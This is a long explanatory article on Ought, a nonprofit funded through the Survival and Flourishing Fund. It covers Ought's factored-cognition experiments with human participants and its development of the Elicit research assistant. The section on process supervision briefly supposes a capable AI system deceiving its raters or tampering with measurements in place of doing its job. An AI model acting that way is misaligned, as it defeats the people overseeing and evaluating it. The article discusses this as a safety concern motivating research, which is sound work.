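# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to Ought, and the Elicit spin-out

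## What Ought was, and what the fund gave it

Between late 2019 and mid-2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $1.15 million in grants to Ought, a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. SFF organises the evaluation of grant applications for wealthy donors, and all of this money came from one of them, Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. The grants were general support, which Ought could spend on any of its work. Over those years, Ought moved from running experiments with human participants to building Elicit, an AI research assistant. In September 2023, it sold its intellectual property to a new company named after the tool.

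### Ought and factored cognition

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought. Civic Intelligence's *Ought Inc*, a digest of its tax return for the year to February 2023, gives 2016 as the year of formation. ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, a year-by-year summary of the returns, lists Jungwon Byun as cofounder and chief operating officer from the year to February 2020 onwards. Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Owain Evans, sat on the board with Stuhlmüller from the earliest return. Ought was small, spending $82,477 in the year to February 2018 and about $1.2 million in each of the years to February 2020 and 2021. In the year to February 2023 it spent $3.1 million and still had only ten employees.

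Ought's first mission statement was to "leverage machine learning to help people think", as quoted in *Ought — General Support (2020)* by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker and one of Ought's main funders. Later tax returns described the mission as scaling up good reasoning, so that machine learning would help as much with reflection as with tasks that have clear short-term outcomes. The difference between these kinds of task matters because a learning system needs feedback. Data on whether people watch a recommended video is available within seconds, but the results of career advice may not be known for decades. Until then, trainers can only reward a program for advice that looks good.

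Ought proposed to get round this with factored cognition, which means dividing a hard piece of thinking among workers who each see only a small part. In a February 2020 funding notice, Ought listed some everyday questions it hoped to help with, including whether eating a lot of bread is really so bad. One way to divide that question would be to ask one worker which illnesses researchers have linked to bread, another whether a particular study had enough participants to show anything, and a third how bread compares with rice. A fourth worker, who sees only those three answers, would then write the reply. No worker has to master the whole subject, and a sceptical reader can check any one step without redoing the rest. The workers can be people, programs or a mixture.

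Ought's work mattered to donors worried about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. When a system knows more than its supervisors, they can't judge its answers just by looking at them, but they may keep some control over it if they can break the judging into steps small enough for a person to check. Ought wrote of evaluating work "too complex for us to evaluate directly", and said that it was working mostly with human experts for the time being, on mechanisms meant to keep working for machine reasoning at very large scale. Open Philanthropy described the aim as organising the work of people and algorithms so that the combination stays aligned with human interests even as the algorithms do more of it. The approach assumes that hard thinking can be split into small pieces without getting worse, and nobody had tested that assumption when the first donors gave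 money.

### How the S-Process turns opinions into sums

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications and has a changing group of independent assessors, called Recommenders, evaluate them so that donors, called Funders, can decide where to give. Recommenders and Funders use a method called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) describes the version that produced Ought's first grants.

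Each Recommender begins by drawing a curve for each applicant that shows how much good an extra dollar would do at different levels of funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) calls this a marginal value function. Recommenders use a curve because the first $50,000 may pay for a researcher whom the organisation badly needs, while the fifth $50,000 may add very little. The Funders supply curves of their own, which determine how much weight each Recommender gets. A spreadsheet then simulates many cases in which the Funders delegate their money to the Recommenders in different ways. The Funders review the results and may adjust the final amounts. Finally, any Recommender can veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, which keeps the grant off the published list but leaves the Funder free to pay it.

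Suppose, as a simplified version of the simulation, that each dollar goes to the applicant its Recommender rates higher. A Funder has $100,000 and trusts two Recommenders, Ann and Ben, equally, so each directs $50,000. The applicants are a laboratory and a library. Ann rates the laboratory's first $40,000 at 8 points a dollar and anything beyond that at 2. Ben rates the laboratory at 0. Both rate the library at 5. Ann's first $40,000 therefore goes to the laboratory and her last $10,000 to the library, while all of Ben's money goes to the library. The laboratory ends up with $40,000 and the library with $60,000. If the Funder had averaged the two sets of ratings instead, the laboratory would have scored at most 4 and the library 5, so the library would have received the whole $100,000. If the Funder trusted Ben three times as much as Ann, she would direct only $25,000, all of it to the laboratory.

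According to its 2019 announcement, SFF intended its system to generally favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund over projects that every Recommender is excited to fund, and the results do not represent the group's average opinion. Six people served as Recommenders in that round, and five agreed to be named: Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Andrew Critch, Eric Rogstad and Oliver Habryka. Critch had also established SFF with Tallinn's support and helped to develop the S-Process. Ought's place on the list shows that none of the six vetoed it. Most likely at least one of them rated it highly, though a Funder's late adjustment could also have raised the amount. SFF did not publish which Recommenders favoured Ought or what the others thought.

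### The grants, and two traps in the records

The fund recommended grants to Ought in three rounds, all for general support. Q4 means the last quarter of a year, and H1 and H2 mean the first and second halves.

| Round | Whose money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | SFF | $100,000 |
| 2019-Q4 | Jaan Tallinn | $150,000 |
| 2021-H2 | Jaan Tallinn | $542,000 |
| 2023-H1 | Jaan Tallinn | $358,000 |
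| All three rounds | | $1,150,000 |

The first two rounds come to $792,000, which is why descriptions of Ought from 2022 speak of nearly $800,000.

The running list of grants on SFF's website gives a different total because, for the 2019-Q4 round, it includes only grants from the fund's own account. It omits all of Tallinn's grants, including the $150,000 for Ought. The grants listed for that round add up to exactly $1,000,000, which can make the list look complete. The 2019 announcement includes both SFF's grants and Tallinn's.

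Tallinn was the donor behind SFF's support for Ought as well as his own, so the two were not independent backers. SFF started in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on threats to human survival, and that money came from Tallinn's donations. The grants SFF lists from its own account for its two 2019 rounds total $1.8 million, including Ought's $100,000, so the starting grant was enough to cover them all.

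Ought ranked lower among the applicants over time. Its combined $250,000 was the second-largest sum on the 2019-Q4 list, behind $300,000 for the Longevity Research Institute and ahead of 18 others. Ought came eighth of 17 in 2021-H2 and sixteenth of 28 in 2023-H1, when it received far less than the $3.2 million for the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded. An S-Process amount depends on what the next dollar would do, so an organisation with money in the bank can rank low even if the Recommenders think highly of its work. Ought's lower rank therefore does not necessarily mean that they had come to think less of its ideas.

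SFF lists no grants to Ought in either 2020 round, in 2021-H1, or in either 2022 round. Ought may not have applied, or may have applied and received nothing. A grant may also have gone unlisted, since SFF does not present its lists as complete. Vetoed grants never appear on them, and Funders can act privately on what they learn in a round.

### Which of the grants Ought received

SFF warned in 2019 that some of the recommended grants it listed might not happen if the Funders found them too difficult or slow to finalise. Ought confirmed its first-round grants in a February 2020 notice, which listed $150,000 from Tallinn and $100,000 from SFF among its new donations. Together they made up about 6.6% of the $3.8 million that Ought announced that day.

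The later two payments are harder to confirm. American charities report their large donors to the tax authority, but the public copies of Ought's returns leave out the names, so the returns can only show whether the amounts fit within the reported totals. Both amounts fit, so the payments probably happened. Ought reported contributions of $766,287 for the year to February 2022. If Tallinn's $542,000 arrived then, it was about 71% of that total. It probably didn't arrive the following year, when contributions came to $5,002,325, because a $5 million gift from another donor would leave only $2,325 for everybody else. For the year to February 2024, Ought reported $1,360,613, which could easily include the $358,000 from 2023-H1.

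### The other funders and their reasons

Tallinn was never Ought's main funder. Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $525,000 in 2018, $1,000,000 over two years in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020. These total $3.1 million, 2.7 times what came through SFF. Christiano gave $900,000 of the sum announced in February 2020, after an earlier grant around 2018. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations that a committee distributes, added about $60,000. Ought reported $14.6 million in contributions for the seven years to February 2024. The three SFF rounds supplied about 8% of that if Tallinn's payments all arrived.

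The largest gift was $5 million from the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Elizabeth's *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* lists it among the gifts FTX made with money stolen from customers, a theft that came to light in November 2022. It is unclear whether Ought received the full amount or had to return any of it.

Ought almost certainly received the full amount. Its contributions for the year to February 2023 were $5,002,325, which matches the gift almost exactly. Ought kept its books on an accrual basis, under which a promise can count as income, but the balance sheet that Civic Intelligence reproduces for the end of that year lists no unpaid pledges. Apart from about $29,000 in small items, the assets are all cash and savings, so whoever gave the $5 million had paid it by then.

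It is less clear whether Ought kept it. At the end of February 2023, more than three months after FTX's bankruptcy, Ought's only liabilities were $217,117 in accounts payable and accrued expenses, so it had not booked any large debt to the FTX estate. Over the following year its net assets fell by about $3.75 million, although it reported a loss of only $250,295. ProPublica's yearly figures do not explain the other $3.5 million. A repayment to the estate could explain it, and so might a transfer connected with that year's sale to the Elicit company. According to the *FTX Examiner Report*, the estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. Elizabeth, who had also received FTX grants, says the period for legal claims ended in November 2024.

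SFF published no reasons for individual grants, so outsiders don't know why its Recommenders wanted to fund Ought. The closest substitute is Open Philanthropy's explanation of its own first grant to Ought, in 2018. Open Philanthropy considered research on deliberation and amplification (roughly, using many small pieces of assisted thinking to reach better judgements than one person could) an important and neglected approach to AI safety. It thought that Ought's plan was flexible and that Stuhlmüller would notice problems and change course. It cited what it called minor indications that Ought was well run, such as an affiliation with the Stanford professor Noah Goodman and a place in a start-up programme. It also said that Christiano was excited by the plan and that it trusted his judgement.

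That last reason deserves some caution because Christiano was simultaneously Open Philanthropy's technical adviser, a donor to Ought and a member of Ought's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed both his advice and his funding, but his support and Open Philanthropy's are not independent opinions of Ought's merits. By 2020 Open Philanthropy's method had come to resemble SFF's. It wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and that it had set the grant amount by aggregating a committee's judgments.

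Some of these reasons may well apply to the SFF grants of the same period, though this can't be assumed. Ought described its donors as a group that took a long-term and "hits-based" approach, meaning that they accept many failures for a few large successes. Ought was writing as a grateful recipient, in a notice that also invited readers to get in touch. Its description fits a process built to follow one enthusiastic Recommender, but is no evidence of what that Recommender was enthusiastic about.

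### Why the money cannot be followed further

General support is pooled with a recipient's other money, so it is harder to trace than a grant for a named project, which has a budget, a deadline and usually a report. All of Ought's net assets in February 2022 and February 2023 were free of donor restrictions, and its tax returns divide spending into programmes, management and fundraising without separating research from product. The remaining evidence is what Ought was doing when each grant arrived and how large the grant was relative to Ought's budget.

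By that measure, the first $250,000 equalled about two and a half months of Ought's spending in the year to February 2021. The $542,000 equalled about four months of spending in the year to February 2022, and the $358,000 a little under two months in the year to February 2024. Crediting Tallinn with 8% of each thing Ought made would be fair as bookkeeping, but it would not show what Ought would have left undone without the money, which is the more interesting question.

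The accounts suggest that little would have stopped at once without the $542,000. Ought held $3.8 million at the end of February 2022. Assuming the $542,000 had arrived by then, Ought would have had $3.2 million without it, enough for two years at that year's rate of spending, or one year at the next year's rate, when spending doubled. The larger reserve may have made Stuhlmüller and Byun readier to hire and to build, but tax returns would not show that.

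## The experiments with human participants, 2018 to 2020

Ought hoped that machines would eventually do the small tasks that factored cognition produces, but at first it tested the idea almost entirely on people. People could already do these tasks, so Ought could study the method before capable machines arrived. The AI systems of the time were too weak. In 2019, for example, Ought used GPT-2, an early language model, to split compound questions into parts and look each part up on Google, and got about 30% of the answers right.

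In a 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller asked the audience to imagine experts who care only about the score their client gives them. A consultant paid by results is a little like this, and so is a machine-learning system trained on a reward. Clients who can't judge the advice need a scoring method that rewards honest help most. Because human and machine experts both pose this problem, Ought could test scoring methods on people.

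### Dividing up the work

Ought began with factored generation, in which participants break a task into easier tasks, pass those on to others and combine the results. In 2018 its contractors built Mosaic, a web app for this. Each participant saw one question and either answered it or wrote subquestions for other people, who could do the same, so the questions formed a tree. By mid-2018 Ought had done only informal trials with one user at a time. It then added automatic scheduling and limits on how long people could work and how much they could read and write.

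Late that year Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Most sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, and participants generally had 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one or two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and warned that it probably hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem.

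Ought (2018) counted roughly 100 participant-hours for the period, split evenly between Mosaic and a simpler experiment called Relay. Relay ran from September to November 2018, and Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans wrote it up two years later in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020). Goldhaber built the software and led the project, with input from Evans and the Ought team. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. Goldhaber was an Ought contractor, so Ought presumably paid for the work from its own budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not yet exist. Ought's funders in 2018 included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that awarded it $225,000 over two years for factored cognition.

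Relay players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that need both insight and a working program. The first player had ten minutes to write notes and code in a shared document and editor. A second player, who had seen none of this, then took over for ten minutes, and so on until somebody got the right answer. Unlike Mosaic, Relay did not require players to divide the problem into subquestions. The time limit was meant to push players to leave manageable pieces for one another.

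The 103 programmers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per problem, and Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The comparison is rough because the hours were spread unevenly, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. The longest chain, of 41 players, made good progress but never found a bug that was in a single line of code. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing all ten minutes of a turn to read. This player got further when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

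Goldhaber and Evans thought that relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for beginners, though they noted that they hadn't compared the two rigorously. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles under any conditions, so it is hard to attribute the failures to dividing up the work. When asked later, Goldhaber said there wasn't much to conclude from the experiment about factored cognition.

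### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which participants divide the work of judging someone else's answer. A participant in a factored generation experiment might list all the nouns in a sentence. In factored evaluation, the participant would see two proposed lists and choose the better one.

One reason for the change was that Ought had found that any interestingly complex task needed an enormous tree of subtasks. Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one. For example, anyone can check a completed Sudoku much faster than they can solve it. If an expert or a machine can already give good answers, there is no point in rebuilding that ability out of small subtasks.

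Ought's remaining reason for factored evaluation was its use in training AI. Factored generation produces examples of good work for a system to copy, but a system that can't copy them exactly also needs feedback on which of its imperfect attempts is better. Factored evaluation compares those attempts, and a trainer can use the result as a reward.

In the talk, Stuhlmüller gave an example based on a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. A judge who hasn't read the article must decide whether the plan could have worked. One expert answers that it had fundamental problems, and another that it could have succeeded if military commanders hadn't opposed it. Both answers sound plausible, so the judge asks for the best argument on one side and learns that a television programme built a boat from the same material. By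 asking further questions, the judge learns that the boat was small and its builders doubted the method would work for an aircraft carrier. By then the judge is only comparing short quotations, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

### The judge and the two experts

Ought turned this into a game, using album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. The judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the review. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to make a wrong answer look right. Neither could lie about what the review said or where a quotation came from.

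The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question opened a new round, in which the experts again gave an honest and a misleading answer. A different judge had to pick between the two answers and could also ask up to six questions. A branch ended only when a judge chose without asking any. If every judge asked all six questions, the third level would have 216 rounds.

By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working over 150 hours a week on these experiments, according to Ought. The trees had become unmanageable again. One ran for over two months and included 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, shared among 22 people, without reaching an answer to the original question. Ought responded with a version in which the experts agreed to explore only one path through the tree and concede everything else.

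Ought had also expected people to develop good questioning strategies as they played. They mostly didn't, and the strategies they did develop were often tricks specific to Pitchfork reviews. Careless mistakes also caused problems, because one wrong choice deep in the tree could let the malicious expert win. Ought planned to give the same piece of work to several people and combine their answers. In October, it concluded that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even for reading comprehension.

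The game also left out part of the problem Stuhlmüller had posed. The malicious expert won by fooling the judge, but Ought told the honest expert to be helpful and trusted them to do it. The game could therefore show whether judges recognise honesty, but not whether experts who care only about their score would choose to be honest.

### The claim-tree experiment

Ought simplified the task for its next experiment. An expert wrote out a complete argument in advance, and each judge checked one step of it instead of having to think of questions.

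The expert, an Ought employee, read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or equally sure that it was false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a claim tree, with subclaims supporting the main claim and quotations supporting each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated its probability, assuming that all the subclaims were true.

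Ought made three versions of each tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1 they saw the claim with quotations, and at depth 2 the tree also had subclaims between the main claim and the quotations. Ought's analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments, including 1,552 for the depth-2 trees. The depth-2 trees had an average of 4.2 steps each, and at least four people judged every step.

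Ought turned the judgments into a verdict with a weakest-link rule, which classified a claim as true only if every step in its tree passed. A step passed if the judges' answer at a chosen percentile beat a chosen threshold score. The 50th percentile is the middle answer, while a low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges.

Here is an invented tree with three subclaims and four judges for each step:

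| Step | Judges' estimates (%) | 25th percentile | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subclaim, given its quotations | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 67.5 | 60.3 |
| Second subclaim, given its quotations | 55, 75, 80, 90 | 70.0 | 55.6 |
| Third subclaim, given its quotations | 20, 65, 70, 80 | 53.8 | 21.4 |
| Main claim, given the subclaims | 65, 70, 85, 95 | 68.8 | 65.2 |

With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, every step passes and the claim counts as true. If the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23 are used instead, the third subclaim fails because of a single judge's estimate of 20, and the whole claim counts as false.

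Ought chose the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23 for its main depth-2 result. These settings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, was 0.91 (10 out of 11). Recall, the share of true claims that were accepted, was 0.42. Accuracy, the share of all 49 verdicts that were correct, was 0.69, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim. Ought cared most about precision because accepting a false claim is the dangerous kind of error.

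### How much the claim trees showed

Ought picked those settings after seeing the data, by searching for the highest recall that kept precision above 0.8. Such a search can easily find settings that look good by luck, as the depth-0 results show. Judges at depth 0 had no evidence, and when Ought asked them for a plain true-or-false guess, they were right on 20 of 51 claims. Yet the best settings for depth 0 gave a precision of 1.0, because they accepted only two claims and both happened to be true.

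Other settings gave much worse results on the same depth-2 judgments. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59, while recall rose to 0.50. The results varied so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same step, and most tended to believe what they read even when the claim was false. The best result came from using the 1st percentile, where the lowest estimate almost decides the outcome, so any one judge can nearly reject a claim alone.

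The experiment also didn't show that longer arguments help, which the approach depends on. Depth 2 accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than the best depth-1 settings, which accepted nine true claims and two false ones. Ought acknowledged that its results didn't establish a difference. Some depth-2 judges had seen more text than the depth-1 judges, which should have given depth 2 an advantage.

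Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually do better. The weakest-link rule makes that difficult. If each claim rests on three others, a depth-5 tree has 121 steps. If judges pass a sound step 99% of the time and their errors are independent, a completely sound argument would pass only about 30% of the time.

Judges who saw only a fragment of an argument could sometimes tell that it was bad. At the 25th percentile, nine of the trees for false claims had a step that scored below 25%, compared with one of the trees for true claims. But the sample was small, and the people who built the trees knew the experiment's purpose and had instructions to choose claims that suited depth 2. Ought called the work exploratory and the method brittle.

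Its study of the errors is more informative than the headline figures. In one case, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic approach to history, not its political statement. The judges missed this, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals. True claims failed too, often because a tree's author had made a mistake, and sometimes because the reviewer's opinion was spread over whole paragraphs and no short quotation captured it.

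Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and published all this on 11 January 2020. It had described a proper comparison of depths as among the most interesting follow-up work, but it moved on to forecasting software instead. In a comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, the researcher Wei Dai later asked whether this was the final report, since the results didn't seem very conclusive and the promised experiments hadn't appeared.

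Ought announced its first SFF grant on 14 February 2020, about a month after the claim-tree report, so SFF's grants almost certainly came too late to pay for any of these experiments. The 2019-Q4 Recommenders had probably read at most the October verdict, unless Ought showed them unpublished results. Recommenders in the 2021 and 2023 rounds could read all the published results.

### Can hard problems be split up at all?

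In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the whole approach was a dead end, in a post he described as a deliberately uncharitable rant. He thought anyone who had worked at a company of more than a dozen people would know how badly humans divide up intellectual work. In his view, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows the law usually write a worse contract together than an owner who is also an expert in law. Assembly lines show that some problems divide well, but an alignment method built on division would need almost every problem to do so, and one part that doesn't divide well could ruin the result.

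Wentworth used Relay as supporting evidence. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. The published account confirms that the notes were a problem, but it also describes a puzzle that players solved by building quickly on each other's work. Wentworth also recalled hearing about an upcoming Ought experiment in the summer of 2019 and predicting that it would fail. That experiment can't have been Relay, which had finished in November 2018.

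Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that a team of AI systems would differ in important ways from a human bureaucracy. Copies of one model would have the same aims, so there would be less office politics. Developers could also work out an elaborate procedure once and have every copy follow it, whereas a company has to train each employee. Before anyone played Relay, Shah had predicted that it would probably fail on the harder puzzles. If both supporters and sceptics of factored cognition expected the failure, it gives little reason to favour either side.

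Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but thought people should then be testing such procedures on humans. The point about shared aims persuaded him less, because in his experience start-ups of about twenty people who all wanted the same thing still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He also worried that in a very large tree the most persuasive messages would travel upwards whether or not they were true, even if every worker was honest. Dai answered that economists mostly explain the inefficiency of organisations by their members' conflicting interests, and that Wentworth hadn't shown why the same problems would persist without such conflicts.

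Much of what went wrong in Relay seems specific to the players. They were mostly strangers with uneven skills and little practice, and they couldn't trust the code they inherited. Copies of a capable model would have fewer of these problems. The bug that remained after 41 players is harder to attribute to the players themselves, because finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. An AI system would have the same difficulty whenever a problem was too big for one copy to understand, but an experiment on hurried programmers can't show how often that would happen.

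The claim trees are probably better evidence for Wentworth's view than Relay is. In the case of the Chinese ban, each subclaim was reasonable, but the connection to the main claim was faulty. A judge with more time might have noticed the missing link, but only someone who knew the rest of the review could have said what the reviewer was excited about. Allowing explanations as rebuttals might have solved this, as Ought suggested, but Ought never tested it.

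Jungwon Byun of Ought, commenting as jungofthewon, thought that people could trade real-world examples for and against factorization endlessly. Byun was more interested in how researchers should change their views in response to results, and asked what preregistration, or fixing an analysis before collecting the data, would look like in alignment research. Wentworth replied that the existing world offers far more evidence than new experiments, at much lower cost.

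Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (October 2020) still listed factored cognition and factored evaluation among "yet unproven approaches". In 2022, Ought said that choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as choosing the method. When an experiment failed, the researchers often couldn't tell whether they had the wrong method or the wrong task. By 2022, they were choosing tasks by building a product and seeing what its users needed.

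## The move to language models and the building of Elicit, 2020 to 2023

Ought had always meant to replace its human participants with machines. In 2019 it tried GPT-2, a language model (a program trained to predict text), on compound questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded most recently. About 30% of the answers were right. Ought also trained GPT-2 to break down estimation problems. To estimate the number of cells in a tiny frog, for example, one can divide the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. GPT-2's steps matched the ones people had written only 15% of the time, even after Ought put its examples into a rigid format. Ought called the two results weak evidence that language models could learn to break down questions.

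The Pitchfork game had shown that people could do such steps, but slowly. By October 2020 Ought wanted to make good reasoning abundant and had concluded that "human work is too expensive" for that.

### Forecasting first

The first version of Elicit, which Ought described that October, was a tool for judgmental forecasting. Forecasters use judgment when they have too little data for a statistical model, as with a new technology or an unusual election. An Elicit user could break a question into smaller ones and attach notes and probabilities to each. For a numerical question, the user estimated how likely the answer was to fall in each of a few ranges, and Elicit drew the full probability curve and showed what else those estimates implied.

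Users still did most of the thinking, but Ought planned to train models on the reasoning steps they recorded, so that Elicit could suggest single considerations at first and whole breakdowns later. Forecasting suited Ought's mission because nobody can train a system by trial and error on predictions that take ten years to check.

Ought soon moved on from forecasting. In a question-and-answer session in August 2022, it said it had stopped developing Ergo, its programming library for forecasters, because it had found that the bottleneck for many forecasts was the research behind them rather than the forecasting software.

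### From forecasts to research papers

Language models had meanwhile become much better. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, with 175 billion parameters compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. In an essay for the OECD, Byun and Stuhlmüller compared the two models on a small puzzle. The prompt gave two definitions with their words, such as "ratio" for a quotient of two quantities, and then a third definition, of a person or thing that precipitates a change, without its word. GPT-3 answered "catalyst", while GPT-2 answered "A firestorm later". GPT-3 needed no training on the task, so Ought could now get many small steps done by describing them in words.

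In December 2020, *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* (jungofthewon, 2020) invited readers of the forum LessWrong to try the new tool. Over the next year Ought built Elicit into an assistant for literature reviews, in which a researcher gathers and weighs the published studies on a question. Ought (2022) said it focused on reviews because reviewers already had well-developed methods to borrow from and because researchers wanted help with this task most. By April 2022 Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users. It was then the only project of Ought's eight-person team, so the SFF grant from late 2021 probably helped pay for it.

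Ought also wanted to measure how close language models were to doing a research assistant's routine work. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) presented 11 classification tasks with practical uses, such as spotting unfair clauses in terms of service. Each task came with instructions and 50 labelled examples, about as many as users of Elicit's classification tool were willing to label. Anyone could submit answers for a larger test set and get an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms.

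People without special expertise averaged 0.735 and GPT-3 averaged 0.627. GPT-3 did especially badly at sorting bank customers' queries into 77 categories, scoring 0.299 to the people's 0.607. It beat the people on three tasks, including the one closest to Elicit's purpose, deciding whether a paper belonged in a systematic review. But its score on that task was 0.516, only slightly above the 0.493 it would have got by giving every paper the same label.

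Humans held the lead on the benchmark for eight months. In May 2022, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* introduced T-Few, a training method that scored 75.8%, compared with 73.5% for humans.

### The case for supervising process

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay Ought published in April 2022, explains why Ought chose not to train Elicit as one large system rewarded whenever users liked the final answer. The essay credits most of its ideas to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a DeepMind researcher.

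Outcome supervision adjusts every part of a system towards a good final result, and the parts need not do anything a person would recognise as a step. Process supervision rewards each step for being the right thing to do, as far as a person can judge beforehand. If a company wanted an AI adviser on hiring, outcome supervision would train it on how past hires turned out, while process supervision would train it to imitate decisions that a well-informed supervisor approved of at the time. Engineers similarly trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood each part of the plan, since they couldn't launch many telescopes to measure how often they worked.

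Ought's first argument, about usefulness, started from the old problem of slow feedback. If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will improve fastest at tasks with quick results. Splitting a long task into short steps that people can judge would let AI also improve at tasks with slower results, such as making policy or predicting the long-term effects of a vaccine.

The other argument was about safety. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they reward a stand-in, such as a high rating, which doesn't fully distinguish good results from results that only seem good. A capable enough system may find it easier to deceive the raters or tamper with the measurements than to do the job. Ought thought developers might avoid this if they understood the role of every component and had reasons to expect each one to perform it. Ought didn't expect to eliminate outcome-based training,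 since each neural network inside such a system still learns that way.

Small steps are easier to check, but a supervisor can still approve one that looks right and is wrong, so process supervision still rewards steps for looking right. The steps also have to fit together, and in the claim-tree experiment judges had passed arguments whose subclaims didn't support the main claim.

Ought conceded that outcome-based training might win anyway. A developer can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training all its parts together, though the parts then lose their separate meanings. In image recognition and language processing, researchers had already moved from structured systems to networks trained as a whole. Ought hoped that a process-based system might resist this by rejecting changes that blurred the roles of its parts, but admitted this was a narrower hope.

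One commenter doubted even that, because the people running such a system would be under strong pressure to optimise for results. They thought process-based systems had a better chance if their parts could be reused, since a company building robot arms could save money by buying a general vision module instead of training its own. Another questioned whether complicated processes are easier to check, since knowing what result a system was trained for might help more in predicting its failures than reading thousands of lines of human-written code.

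### One question through Elicit

The OECD essay used the question "What is the impact of creatine on cognition?" Ought (2022) published the steps that Elicit followed, as of 25 April that year, to answer such a question.

Elicit first dropped common words such as "the" from the user's question and sent the remaining keywords to Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. It retrieved the titles and abstracts of the top 1,000 results. Two language models, one after the other, ranked these by relevance to the question, and Elicit kept the best eight.

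Ought had trained a version of GPT-3 further on about 2,000 examples. For each of the eight papers, this model wrote a sentence on what the abstract implied about creatine and cognition. Other models extracted details such as the number of participants and the dose, and a simpler program checked whether the study was a randomised controlled trial, in which participants are assigned to treatment at random. Elicit put all this in a table with one row per paper.

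Users could click on a row to read the abstract and see which passages an answer came from. Elicit also listed later papers that seemed to criticise the study's methods. If users starred a good paper, Elicit would search its references and the papers that cited it. Ought first called the summary column "Answer to your question", but renamed it "Takeaway from abstract" because the old name sounded too strong and hid where the answer came from.

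Ought told users to think of Elicit's content as 80–90% accurate. At that rate, a table with eight papers and five columns would contain four to eight wrong entries. A careful user could find these by opening the papers, but it was much harder to notice when the ranking had left out a relevant study. One user in the August 2022 session had searched for topics they knew and found that studies they expected were missing. Elicit also summarised a bad study in the same way as a good one, leaving the user to judge quality from clues such as sample size and citations.

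### Finding the step that fails

Dividing the work this way helps developers as well as users. When a program makes hundreds of calls to a language model and gets the answer wrong, the developer needs to know which call went wrong. Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) for this and announced it in September 2022, together with a tutorial on factored cognition. The free tool records every call and displays them all as a tree. The developer can open any call to see the exact text sent to the model and the text it returned.

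*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought used it. A developer starts with a program with very few steps and runs it on papers for which people have already written the correct answers. The developer then looks for the step that caused each error, splits or otherwise repairs it, and runs the program again.

One task was to find out whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. Elicit's existing method picked the single most relevant paragraph and asked GPT-3 to answer from it. For a trial of vitamin C, it picked a paragraph comparing results for the vitamin C and placebo groups, but the paper described the placebo, a sugar solution, elsewhere. The method wrongly classified 14 of 48 trials, and in all 14 cases it had failed to pick the paragraph that stated most clearly that there was a placebo.

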